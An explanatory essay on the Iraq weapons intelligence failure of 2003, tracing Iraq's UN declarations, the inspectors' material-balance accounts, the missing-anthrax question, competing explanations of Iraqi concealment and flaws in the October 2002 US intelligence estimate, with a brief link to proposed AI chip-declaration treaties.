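# The 2003 Iraq weapons intelligence failure and the credibility of later compliance accusations

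## Iraq's duty to declare its weapons and what was found after the invasion

In 2002 and early 2003 the United States, backed by the United Kingdom, accused Iraq of hiding stocks of chemical and biological weapons and lying about them to the United Nations. The two governments gave this as their main public reason for invading Iraq in March 2003. The teams that searched Iraq after the invasion found no such stocks. US intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had both kinds of weapon in their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgment.

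Such a charge is a compliance accusation, a public claim by one state that another has broken an arms-control duty. Iraq's duty was to make a declaration, a formal statement of the controlled items a state holds. Governments have made many compliance accusations since 2003, and listeners have often compared them with the one against Iraq. Accusations would face the same difficulty under the treaties some researchers have proposed for artificial intelligence, which would have rival states declare how many advanced AI chips they own.

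### The ceasefire terms and Iraq's first declarations

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up nuclear-weapons work and accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Within fifteen days it had to declare the "locations, amounts and types" of all these items. Inspectors would check the declaration, visit other sites they chose and oversee the destruction. The ban on Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all of this.

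The Council gave the chemical, biological and missile work to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

According to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq made its first declaration on 18 April 1991. It listed some chemical weapons and 53 Scud-type missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. In March 1992 Iraq disclosed another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons. The first declaration could therefore have been accurate about all 53 missiles it listed and still have been incomplete, because it left out most of the missiles.

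Iraq said in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed most of the undeclared items in the summer of 1991. This broke resolution 687, which required supervision, and did lasting damage to Iraq's case because no inspector had seen the destruction. When UNSCOM asked for records of it, Iraq repeatedly answered that they no longer existed or could not be found. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's last chairman, wrote in *The Iraq Crisis* (1998) that this answer had very often proved false, because inspectors came across the documents or Iraq changed its story and produced them.

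Iraq's worst deception concerned its biological programme. It denied having one in April 1991, claimed that August to have done only "defensive" research, and kept to that claim for almost four years. In the spring of 1995 its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM that Iraq would "satisfy" it on biology if its June report on missiles and chemicals was favourable. Charles Duelfer, who later led the search for Iraq's weapons as special advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), described the offer in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). UNSCOM's report was favourable enough, and on 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme but denied ever putting the agents into weapons.

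On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran all the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest biological declaration and admitted that it had made biological weapons. It also led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm, which led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and the pre-war nuclear programme. If the Council had accepted Iraq's account in June and lifted sanctions, it would have made a false negative (a finding of compliance when there is a violation). Al Hakam, the main factory for biological agents, was still standing, and UNSCOM did not have it destroyed until a year later.

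These events gave observers good reason to distrust Iraq's next declaration, and Iraq's later conduct gave them more. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a site filmed Iraqis burning documents and dumping the ash into a river. That same month, an international panel unanimously rejected Iraq's fifth "full, final and complete" biological weapons disclosure as incomplete and technically flawed.

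Inspections broke down in 1998. Iraq suspended them on 5 August and stopped UNSCOM's routine monitoring on 31 October, then backed down on 14 November when American and British air strikes were imminent. A month later the IAEA told the Council that it had received enough cooperation to do its work, but Butler reported that UNSCOM had not. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December, and the United States and Britain began 70 hours of strikes the same day. *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*, in Arms Control Today, noted that the two governments had ordered the strikes on 13 December, two days before Butler reported. Press stories citing Russian, Chinese and UN officials alleged that he had collaborated with the Americans, which he denied. Russia and China called the strikes illegal, and Iraq announced that the inspectors would never return.

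### Resolution 1441 and the declaration of December 2002

The UN carried out no weapons inspections in Iraq for almost four years. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq did not agree to admit it until September 2002, when President George W. Bush was threatening war.

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. The Council found that Iraq was already in "material breach" (a violation grave enough to release the other side from an agreement) of its duties, and offered it a "final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including civilian work in the same fields. Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions"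 in the declaration and a failure to comply and cooperate would be a further material breach.

The resolution's wording was ambiguous. The Council joined the two failings with "and", which suggests that a faulty declaration would not be a breach by itself. The UN's press summary, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), left out the second failing and treated any single omission as a breach. Members disagreed about who would decide whether Iraq was in breach. China and Russia stressed that only UNMOVIC and the IAEA could report violations, and France welcomed the removal of any automatic step to war. The American representative replied that nothing in the text prevented a state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing the Council's resolutions.

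Iraq delivered its declaration, which ran to more than 12,000 pages with supporting documents, on 7 December. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Iraq claimed in the declaration that it had no current programmes for weapons of mass destruction. UNMOVIC, in its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), found little new information in it about banned weapons. The biological part essentially rearranged the September 1997 disclosure, which the international panel had rejected, and the chemical and missile parts dated from 1996.

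Iraq did provide new information on its activities since 1998, especially on missiles, including test data showing that two new types had exceeded the permitted range. UNMOVIC ruled that one of them, the Al Samoud 2, was a prohibited weapon and ordered its destruction. Iraq had destroyed 72 of the missiles by the time the inspectors left. The inspectors' clearest case of a banned weapon was therefore one that Iraq had declared. Iraq was less candid about the imported engines used in such missiles. It had declared 131, but UNMOVIC eventually put the total at 380.

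Blix and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council on 19 December that the declaration left the old questions unanswered. Secretary of State Colin Powell went further the same day and called the gaps "another material breach". The State Department published a list of omissions to support the charge.

Inspectors had resumed work on 27 November. The Arms Control Association, in *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, counted 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites and 237 IAEA inspections at 148. Iraq gave inspectors prompt access to nearly every site. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results up to then matched Iraq's declarations. Inspectors also found more than a dozen empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents. Access to Iraqi scientists was more limited, and UNMOVIC got only 14 of the 54 private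 interviews it requested.

All this effort resolved few of the open questions, partly because the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq said, for example, that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 aerial bombs built to carry biological agents. No inspector had seen this, so Iraqi workers had to dig up the site while UNMOVIC counted the fragments. Together with the remains from an earlier UNSCOM dig, these accounted for 128 bombs. The other 29 stayed "unaccounted for", meaning that the records and remains could not show whether they still existed, were gone, or had never existed.

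On 14 February 2003, Blix told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," referring to items Iraq had not accounted for, though he did not rule it out either (UN News, *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq*, 2003). If the items did not exist, he wanted credible evidence of that from Iraq. In the same briefing, printed as *Report by Hans Blix*, he conceded that Iraq might not find this easy in every case, but held that finding the evidence was not the inspectors' job. The rule made sense for a government with Iraq's history, but a state that had destroyed both its weapons and its paperwork could look much like one that was hiding weapons.

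Powell presented American intelligence to the UN Security Council on 5 February. France, Russia and China still wanted inspections to continue, and on 17 March the United States gave up seeking a vote on a further resolution. The inspectors left Iraq the next day, and the invasion began on 19 March. Blix told the Council in June that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes.

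### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Bush administration set up the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003, with about 1,500 staff, to find the weapons. Its first chief, the former UN inspector David Kay, reported in October that he had found remnants of programmes, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons. Kay resigned in January 2004, and his successor, Charles Duelfer, published the group's main report on 30 September 2004.

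The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's weapons capability ended in 1991. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had ever resumed producing chemical munitions. Saddam also ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the expertise behind it decayed. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but it kept expanding its Al Hakam facility until 1994 and abandoned the biological programme only in late 1995. Iraq had therefore told the truth on the main question in 2003, which was whether it still had banned weapons.

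The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraqi officials kept giving the UN false information about how they had disposed of their bulk biological agent, right up to the invasion. Iraq also never declared the covert laboratories where its intelligence service tested poisons, sometimes on human subjects. One official had kept biological seed stocks, the starter cultures for growing agents, until the group recovered them in 2003. The United States was therefore right that Iraq's declaration was incomplete, but wrong to claim that the missing parts were weapons.

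The group also concluded that Saddam wanted first to end sanctions and then to rebuild some of the weapons capability he had lost, with an emphasis on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about stocks. The group found no written plan and no staff of planners. It relied largely on what Saddam's lieutenants had understood from his occasional remarks and from years of working with him, and many of these men were prisoners who feared prosecution. The group was more concrete about capability, finding that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to.

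Before the war, American analysts judged that the Musayyib ammunition depot had the strongest link to chemical weapons of any storage site in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group investigated the depot at length and found that no chemical weapons activity had taken place there. The analysts' judgment was a false positive, a finding of violation where there is none, and so was the broader accusation that Iraq had hidden weapons stocks.

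The searchers may have missed something, because they could not examine all of Iraq's enormous stock of conventional munitions, looters had stripped many sites, and violence ended site visits in November 2004. In a closing note for the Iraq Survey Group in March 2005, Duelfer left unresolved some reports that Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war. He expected any surprise to involve biological weapons, because their facilities are small, but he thought that with so many of the people involved in custody, somebody would probably have hinted at it.

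Old chemical munitions did keep turning up. Duelfer's note mentions a very limited number, all made before 1990, but the number grew after his team left. A 2014 New York Times investigation, republished by NDTV, found that American troops had secretly reported roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. Such munitions had wounded American and American-trained Iraqi troops on at least six occasions. Just Security's *Chemical Weapons and Secrecy* pointed out that the weapons predated 1991 and were not evidence of an active programme. The National Intelligence Estimate had described programmes that were still running, but some commentators still took the discovery as a belated vindication of the case for war. Resolution 687 covered chemical weapons of any age, so a shell that Iraq had lost track of was strictly a gap in its accounts, though it came from an arsenal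 whose existence Iraq had acknowledged in April 1991.

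## How gaps in Iraq's accounts were read as hidden weapons

About half of the charges the United States made against Iraq's December 2002 declaration were based on old gaps in the UN inspectors' accounts, not on new intelligence. Iraq had once had certain shells, bombs, chemicals and bacterial nutrients, and it could not show convincingly that it had used, lost or destroyed them. American officials treated many of these gaps as weapons that Iraq still held.

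### How a material balance works

Inspectors found the gaps by drawing up material balances. A material balance is an account that sets what a state produced or acquired against what it used, destroyed or still holds:

remainder = (produced + imported) − (used + destroyed + still held)

If a state reported making 100 shells, fired 60, destroyed 30 in front of inspectors and has 5 in a depot, 5 are unaccounted for. They may be in a hidden bunker, a crew may have blown them up without recording it, or the factory may have made only 95. The subtraction gives the same result in each case, so inspectors need other evidence to tell which is true.

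The figures for Iraq were much less certain. Where production records were missing, UNSCOM estimated output from the available equipment and raw materials, which gives the most Iraq could have made. Inspectors could fully credit only destruction they could confirm, and they had not seen Iraq's secret destruction in 1991. Both problems increased the amount left unaccounted for. They were worst for bulk agents, precursor chemicals and missile fuel, which leave no casings to count.

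A material balance based on imports can also underestimate how much agent a state could make, because the state may produce some of the ingredients itself. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraqi scientists had developed a bacterial growth nutrient from milk and corn by-products, which UN inspectors would have had no way to track. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq used it to grow anthrax after 1991.

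UNMOVIC completed *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, the fullest account of what remained open, on 6 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion. Its staff started from two reports of early 1999, one by UNSCOM and one by an expert panel, and added later material, including Iraq's new declaration. They identified about 100 unresolved issues and grouped them into 29 clusters. UNMOVIC had evidence that conflicted with Iraq's account in only "a few cases". In the others, Iraq had not supplied convincing evidence to support its account.

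One cluster on UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues concerned BZ, a psychoactive chemical with military uses. UNMOVIC had no indication that Iraq had ever produced it on a pilot or industrial scale, but kept the issue open because Iraq had not identified all the compounds it had studied. Listing an issue did not mean that UNMOVIC suspected a hidden stock.

### The State Department's list of omissions

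The State Department's fact sheet of 19 December 2002, *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration to the United Nations*, had eight headings. Four covered old accounting gaps, three covered new American claims, and one, on drone aircraft, covered both.

| Heading | What the State Department alleged | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax and other agents | Iraq had not accounted for at least 2,160 kg of growth media | UNSCOM |
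| VX nerve agent | Iraq had not answered questions about production | UNSCOM and outside experts, 1999 |
| Chemical and biological munitions | Iraq had no credible evidence of what became of 550 mustard shells and 400 aerial bombs, and had not accounted for hundreds of tons or more of precursor chemicals | UNSCOM, January 1999, for the shells and bombs |
| Empty munitions | Iraq had not accounted for nearly 30,000 | Old accounting gap, with no source given |
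| Drone aircraft | Iraq denied any link to spraying chemical or biological agents | Iraq's 1995 admission about a converted MiG-21, plus a new claim about current aircraft |
| Ballistic missiles | Iraq had made fuel for an undeclared class of missile and tested another beyond 150 km | New claim |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had left out attempts to buy uranium from Niger | New intelligence |
| Mobile biological facilities | Iraq had left them out | New intelligence |

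Later investigation discredited the new claims about Niger and mobile laboratories. The new charge about missile range was correct if it referred to the Al Samoud 2, as seems likely, because UNMOVIC later ruled that missile a prohibited weapon.

The old gaps were real, and the State Department mostly described them accurately at first. But after describing the missing shells and bombs, it asked what the Iraqi regime was "trying to hide" by withholding the information. In asking this, the department assumed Iraq had the information and a guilty reason for withholding it. Under the heading on empty munitions, it asked, "Where are these munitions?"

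In three sentences on anthrax, the State Department turned a gap in Iraq's accounts into an undeclared stock. UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq "did not verifiably account for" 2,160 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. The State Department calculated that this was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared, as well as smaller amounts of two other agents. It then asked why the declaration ignored "these dangerous agents in its tally". The department had calculated what Iraq could have grown with the missing media and then wrote as if Iraq had grown it, though nobody had shown that Iraq ever made 26,000 litres.

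At the end of the list, the department ruled out "mere accidents, editing oversights or technical mistakes" and called all the gaps "material omissions". This excluded the possibility that Iraq could not document an item because the records were gone, or that the item had never existed.

### The missing anthrax

Anthrax was one of the few cases in which inspectors had evidence against Iraq's account. Any hidden anthrax could also have remained dangerous, because spores in liquid could survive for fifteen years in proper storage and dried spores could last indefinitely. UNMOVIC judged that botulinum toxin, which Iraq had made in larger amounts, would no longer be active after so many years, so a missing stock of it would have posed little danger.

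Iraq declared it had made 20 litres of anthrax at its Al Salman site in 1989 and 8,425 litres at Al Hakam in 1990, for a total of 8,445. It said it had made none in 1991 and had used no other plant. It had put some of the agent into 50 bombs and five missile warheads, which left about 3,400 litres. Iraq said it had stored the rest at Al Hakam and destroyed it there in July and August 1991.

UNSCOM checked the total by estimating how much Iraq could have produced. The estimate was about 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on the capacity of the fermenters (the tanks in which bacteria grow), and about 15,000 to 25,000 litres based on the missing growth media. An Iraqi annual report for Al Hakam, which UNSCOM considered credible, supported Iraq's figure for that plant in 1990.

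Other findings did not fit Iraq's account. UNSCOM detected anthrax in two fermenters and a mobile tank at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Daura, where Iraq said it had made none. Samples from destroyed warheads suggested that at least seven had held anthrax, more than the five Iraq had declared. UNSCOM did find live anthrax at the declared disposal site, but did not consider this enough to confirm how much Iraq had destroyed there, or when.

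UNMOVIC had what it called credible information that, at the start of the 1991 war, Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent than it had declared, and judged that the extra was most likely all anthrax. Iraq also had a reason to make more agent, because it had been converting aircraft fuel tanks to spray it, and the twelve planned tanks would have needed over 24,000 litres.

The fermenters at Al Hakam and the vaccine plant could together have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991. That would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, a growth medium, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

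UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of biological agent away from Al Hakam, about half of it anthrax. Iraq had ordered dangerous materials out of its weapons plants by 15 January 1991, so it would have been odd to leave anthrax, its most valuable agent, at Al Hakam to be bombed.

UNMOVIC thought it unlikely that Iraq had brought this agent back to Al Hakam for destruction in July, when inspectors were already in the country and staff were cleaning the site to hide its past. UNMOVIC therefore thought it "highly probable" that the destruction Iraq described had not taken place. It had a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which "may still exist".

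| Basis of the figure | Anthrax (litres) |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM, from fermenter capacity | 22,000–39,000 |
| UNSCOM, from missing growth media | 15,000–25,000 |
| State Department, from missing growth media | 26,000 |
| UNMOVIC, probable undeclared production | about 7,000 |
| UNMOVIC, presumed not destroyed | about 10,000 |

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group confirmed much of this reasoning. In an annex on *Bulk BW Agents*, it concluded that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax. One former member of the biological programme said Iraq had made the undeclared agent with about 550 kilograms of growth medium that it had reported as "lost". Another Iraqi said production at Al Hakam continued until the day before the 1991 war and that the vaccine plant had also made anthrax. A manager at the vaccine plant remembered smelling the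 medium from a closed-off section two or three times a week.

UNMOVIC was also right that Iraq had moved the anthrax, but it wrongly presumed that any Iraq had not destroyed at Al Hakam still existed. Iraqi scientists and officials named other places where staff had disposed of it, including the desert north of Baghdad.

The most important site was at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators that her staff had taken anthrax from there in April 1991 and kept it in a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces. According to The Washington Times (2005), when they were ordered in July 1991 to destroy all biological agents at once, they deactivated the anthrax with chemicals and dumped it on ground surrounded by a barracks of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam.

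Taha's team never told the UN that it had dumped anthrax within sight of the palace. The Iraq Survey Group's main explanation was that the scientists were afraid the regime would find out. When Iraq admitted to its biological programme in 1995, they left out where they had moved the agent and where they had dumped it, and they kept to that story until the invasion. The Survey Group could not establish how senior the officials who knew the secret were. The official responsible for biological weapons under Hussein Kamel probably knew, but denied it.

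The evidence for this account is incomplete. It comes largely from interviews, some with prisoners, and the Iraq Survey Group could not find physical evidence of the extra production. UNMOVIC called Taha's disclosure "perhaps the most significant new information" on the biological side and suggested testing the ground at Radwaniyah. The Iraq Survey Group could not prove that Iraq had destroyed all the agent, but saw "only a very small chance" that it had kept any until 2003.

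Iraq's declaration was therefore false on the amount of anthrax produced, when production stopped, and where the agent went, and an accusation limited to those points would have been correct. Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist and former weapons inspector who later took part in the group's interrogations, described the mistake in a March 2005 story carried by Fox News: "We knew there was a lie, but we jumped to the wrong conclusions."

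### How Blix and Washington described the same gaps

UNMOVIC also reached the wrong conclusion about the anthrax. Its "strong presumption" went further than Blix had three weeks earlier, when he warned the Council not to assume that unaccounted-for items existed. But UNMOVIC wrote "may still exist", meaning that it had no grounds for confidence that the anthrax was gone. It said Iraq could change this assessment by handing over any remaining anthrax or giving evidence of its destruction, and by explaining the traces at the vaccine plant and the missing growth media. In February, Powell told the Council that the same discrepancy was "evidence, not conjecture."

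The discrepancy was evidence that Iraq's account was false, but it was much weaker evidence that Iraq still had a stock of anthrax in 2003. To conclude that it did, an analyst had to assume that Iraq had preserved the anthrax for twelve years and that people would lie about it only to protect a weapon, but the scientists had lied to protect themselves.

The difference in wording also affected what each side thought should happen next. UNMOVIC treated an unresolved issue as a reason to keep inspecting. It accepted that some questions might never be answered, and suggested that in some cases tighter long-term monitoring of Iraq's plants could make up for gaps in the old records. The State Department had already treated the gaps as violations, which later monitoring could not remedy.

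A government with no anthrax could not hand any over, so Iraq could satisfy UNMOVIC only with evidence. In February 2003 Iraq proposed using advanced technology to measure what it had poured out at its declared disposal site. UNMOVIC doubted that this would settle the matter. Even a perfect measurement there would have missed the anthrax at Radwaniyah, which was not the site Iraq had declared.

### Why Iraq could not prove its case

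Iraq had created much of the problem in 1991 by destroying weapons in secret. It told UNSCOM that it had done this to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", but the secrecy made the process much longer. Even after admitting to the destruction, Iraq could not give a convincing account of it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors, explained in a 2023 Oxford lecture that the security services had carried out much of the work and the leadership refused to implicate them in any declaration.

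A CIA review after the war found that Iraq had destroyed most of the documents that could have confirmed its secret destruction of weapons (quoted in Reid Pauly, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, 2025). Some of the surviving papers would have cleared Iraq of one charge but exposed it to another. For example, Iraq hid documents on how it had used and destroyed its Scud missile fuel because they would have shown that it had secretly made one of the fuel's ingredients before 1991. Without those documents, inspectors saw only that the fuel was unaccounted for.

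Saddam's government also had much less control over its own staff than outsiders assumed. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials sometimes spent hours pleading with subordinates to cooperate with inspectors and insisting that the order was genuine. Some people ignored the order, and others hid valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their own gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said that Iraq had no weapons.

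Foreign enemies gave Saddam Hussein another possible reason to leave it unclear whether Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group named Iran as the main influence on his weapons policy. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives. He might have preferred that Iran not know for certain that those weapons were gone.

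### The cheater's dilemma and its rivals

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* that revealing more about Iraq's past programmes would make the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but that the Council would not lift them if Iraq's leaders went on denying. The leaders' trouble in getting subordinates to carry out orders made both options worse.

In 1991, Iraqi scientists wanted to declare all their weapons programmes at once, because they thought inspectors would find programmes that large anyway. Hussein Kamel persuaded the leadership to declare only what the outside world already knew. This created a dilemma for Iraq, because each new admission also proved that an earlier declaration had been false.

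By 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological programme, and Tariq Aziz wanted to admit to it. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons inside its chemical accounts, so an honest answer about the biological programme would force inspectors to reopen the chemical file. The leadership compromised in July 1995 by admitting that Iraq had made biological agent but denying that it had put any into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer called this ridiculous, since there was no sensible reason to make so much agent and not use it in weapons. To inspectors it looked like another attempt to save the programme, although Iraqi officials were trying to avoid a new round of accounting.

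Events then seemed to confirm Kamel's view that honesty would hurt Iraq. The CIA concluded in a later review that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean while saving face when it handed over its hidden documents after Kamel's defection. But the documents contained things the UN had not suspected. According to the review, which Pauly quotes, they strengthened the Western view of Iraq as "a successful and efficient deceiver".

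Iraqi officials removed some historical details from the December 2002 declaration that they had declared in earlier years, because they feared the United States would use anything ambiguous to justify an invasion. They also told staff at inspection sites never to mention nerve gas. They meant to avoid trouble, but outsiders could easily take these precautions for a cover-up.

Earlier that year, Iraq had considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. In the internal correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer read, officials objected that publication would expose former suppliers, reveal missile details or break rules against spreading weapons knowledge, but none objected that it would expose an active programme.

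A popular rival explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran and others think he might still have chemical or biological weapons, and accepted that this would also make the United States suspicious. The National Security Archive reads Saddam's own explanations this way, and holds that Iraq's leaders saw ambiguity about their weapons as a necessary part of their defence. UN inspectors suggested to Washington and London as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want to look disarmed and weak to its neighbours. Investigators reached a similar conclusion after 2003, but Braut-Hegghammer noted that some of the same people were involved both times, so the later conclusion is weak as independent support.

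The theory that Saddam was bluffing fits badly with what Iraqi leaders said among themselves. Saddam had many of his high-level meetings recorded, and American forces captured the recordings. Pauly found no new evidence in Iraqi records that Saddam was deliberately keeping up the false impression that Iraq had hidden weapons. In 1998 Saddam told his advisers he feared even they might think Iraq still had some, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

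Iraq's behaviour in 2002 is also hard to explain as a bluff. It told the world it had no weapons and tried to remove anything from its sites that might suggest otherwise. A bluff would not explain the anthrax case either, in which the scientists were hiding the facts from their own government. Worry about Iran may have made Saddam less eager to clear up doubts, especially in the early 1990s, but it was probably not the main reason Iraq failed to do so.

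Alternatively, Iraq may have hidden its past programmes so it could restart them later. The CIA took this view in October 1991, judging that Iraq wanted to preserve future options more than it feared revealing past misconduct. There was good evidence for this view at the time. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam ordered the work to resume immediately after the 1991 war. Obeidi at first thought the cover-ups were meant to save the nuclear programme, but by 1993 he saw them more as a reaction to foreign pressure. Braut-Hegghammer argued that the CIA's original judgment was sensible but that governments never seriously revisited it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

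Pauly accepts much of the cheater's dilemma but thinks it blames Iraq's internal disorder too much. He argues that Iraq had little reason to confess because the United States never convinced it that confession would be rewarded. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

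Pauly's argument explains the end of cooperation in 1998 well. It also fits 1995, when Iraq made its largest disclosures after Kamel had defected and could reveal everything anyway. Pauly concedes that it does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he still had no promise of relief. It also explains less about the anthrax, because no American promise would have made it safe for Taha to tell Saddam that her staff had dumped it near his palace.

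The two explanations are most convincing together. Iraqi leaders believed that telling the truth would bring more punishment, and some of their subordinates had separate reasons to be afraid. Neither explanation excuses Iraq, which had built the weapons and lied about them for years. After his capture, Saddam acknowledged to American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake not to make a complete disclosure, he called it a very good question and did not answer.

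By early 2003 Iraqi officials had begun to offer more. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, made a series of proposals for settling the remaining questions. Blix thought the proposals could have been carried out within months, perhaps weeks, although some quantities would never have been certain. Al-Saadi and his colleagues expected a war whatever they did. After the invasion, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former American inspector asked them about old gaps in the material balance, because they had assumed such questions had only been a pretext.

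## How the intelligence sources and analysis went wrong

American intelligence agencies started from the gaps in Iraq's accounts, but they also believed they had fresh evidence that Iraq was making weapons. The most important pieces were a shipment of aluminium tubes, an informant code-named "Curveball", and satellite photographs of tanker trucks. All three proved wrong, as did a set of papers about uranium from Niger, which carried less weight with most of the agencies but became more famous.

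Two official inquiries later reviewed the secret files. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. A commission appointed by President Bush, usually called the WMD Commission, published its findings on Iraq in 2005 in a chapter titled *Case Study*.

### The October 2002 Estimate

The agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, according to the Senate committee's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. In September 2002 several senators, who expected to vote on a war, asked for one. Officials circulated a first draft on 23 September, held a single all-day meeting with analysts on the 25th, and had the agency heads approve the text on 1 October. They told the committee that they would ideally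 have had about three months.

To save time, the drafters took passages from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the office that manages Estimates, thought nobody held different views, so outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

The White House released the main conclusions in July 2003, and Peter King, a Republican congressman, put them into the Congressional Record in *Key Judgments* (King, 2003). The table compares them with the Iraq Survey Group's findings.

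| Judgment in the Estimate | Confidence | Dissent in the released text | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, and has resumed production | High that it has weapons | None | No stocks and no production after 1991 |
| Iraq has biological weapons, and mobile plants to make more | High that it has weapons | None | No stocks and no mobile plants |
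| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department; Energy Department on the tubes only | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Iraq is developing a drone, probably to spray biological agents | Not listed | Air Force | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the 150 km limit | High | None | Correct |
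| Iraq has hidden up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | Not listed separately | None | None kept after 1991 |

The agencies' stated confidence about Iraq's nuclear programme was not entirely consistent. The WMD Commission reported that they had only moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. But the Estimate listed among its high-confidence judgments that Iraq was continuing its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs".

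The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many parts of these programmes, which they blamed on Iraqi concealment. They also judged with high confidence that they were not detecting parts of the programmes. The Senate committee pointed out that this made Iraq's programmes sound bigger than the evidence showed. The agencies did not explain that they also lacked the information to rule out that the programmes were dormant.

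The broadest dissent came from the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR). In the published *Key Judgments* of the October 2002 Estimate, INR accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to maintain related capabilities. But it did not think the evidence showed a full programme, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. In an annex, it called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

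The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed with the CIA about the tubes but still thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, including attempts to buy magnets and the reports about African uranium. The WMD Commission called this "a flawed analytical position" because that evidence was so thin.

Air Force intelligence dissented on Iraq's drones, which it thought were too small to have been designed mainly for chemical or biological attack. Other agencies had worried that Iraq might target the United States, because an Iraqi buying network had tried to get mapping software that covered American territory. Iraqi officials later said the software had come in a package with autopilots they had bought. By March 2003, before the invasion, the CIA was telling senior officials that it was unclear whether the attempted purchase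 showed any intention to attack.

A week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version of the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) that was less cautious than the classified one. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, found "striking differences" between the two texts. An appendix by the Australian Parliament, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, marks the words and sentences missing from the public version.

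### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. Iraq could have wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed in a cylinder called a rotor. It could also have wanted them as bodies for small artillery rockets, and it already had one of the right diameter, the 81-millimetre Nasser.

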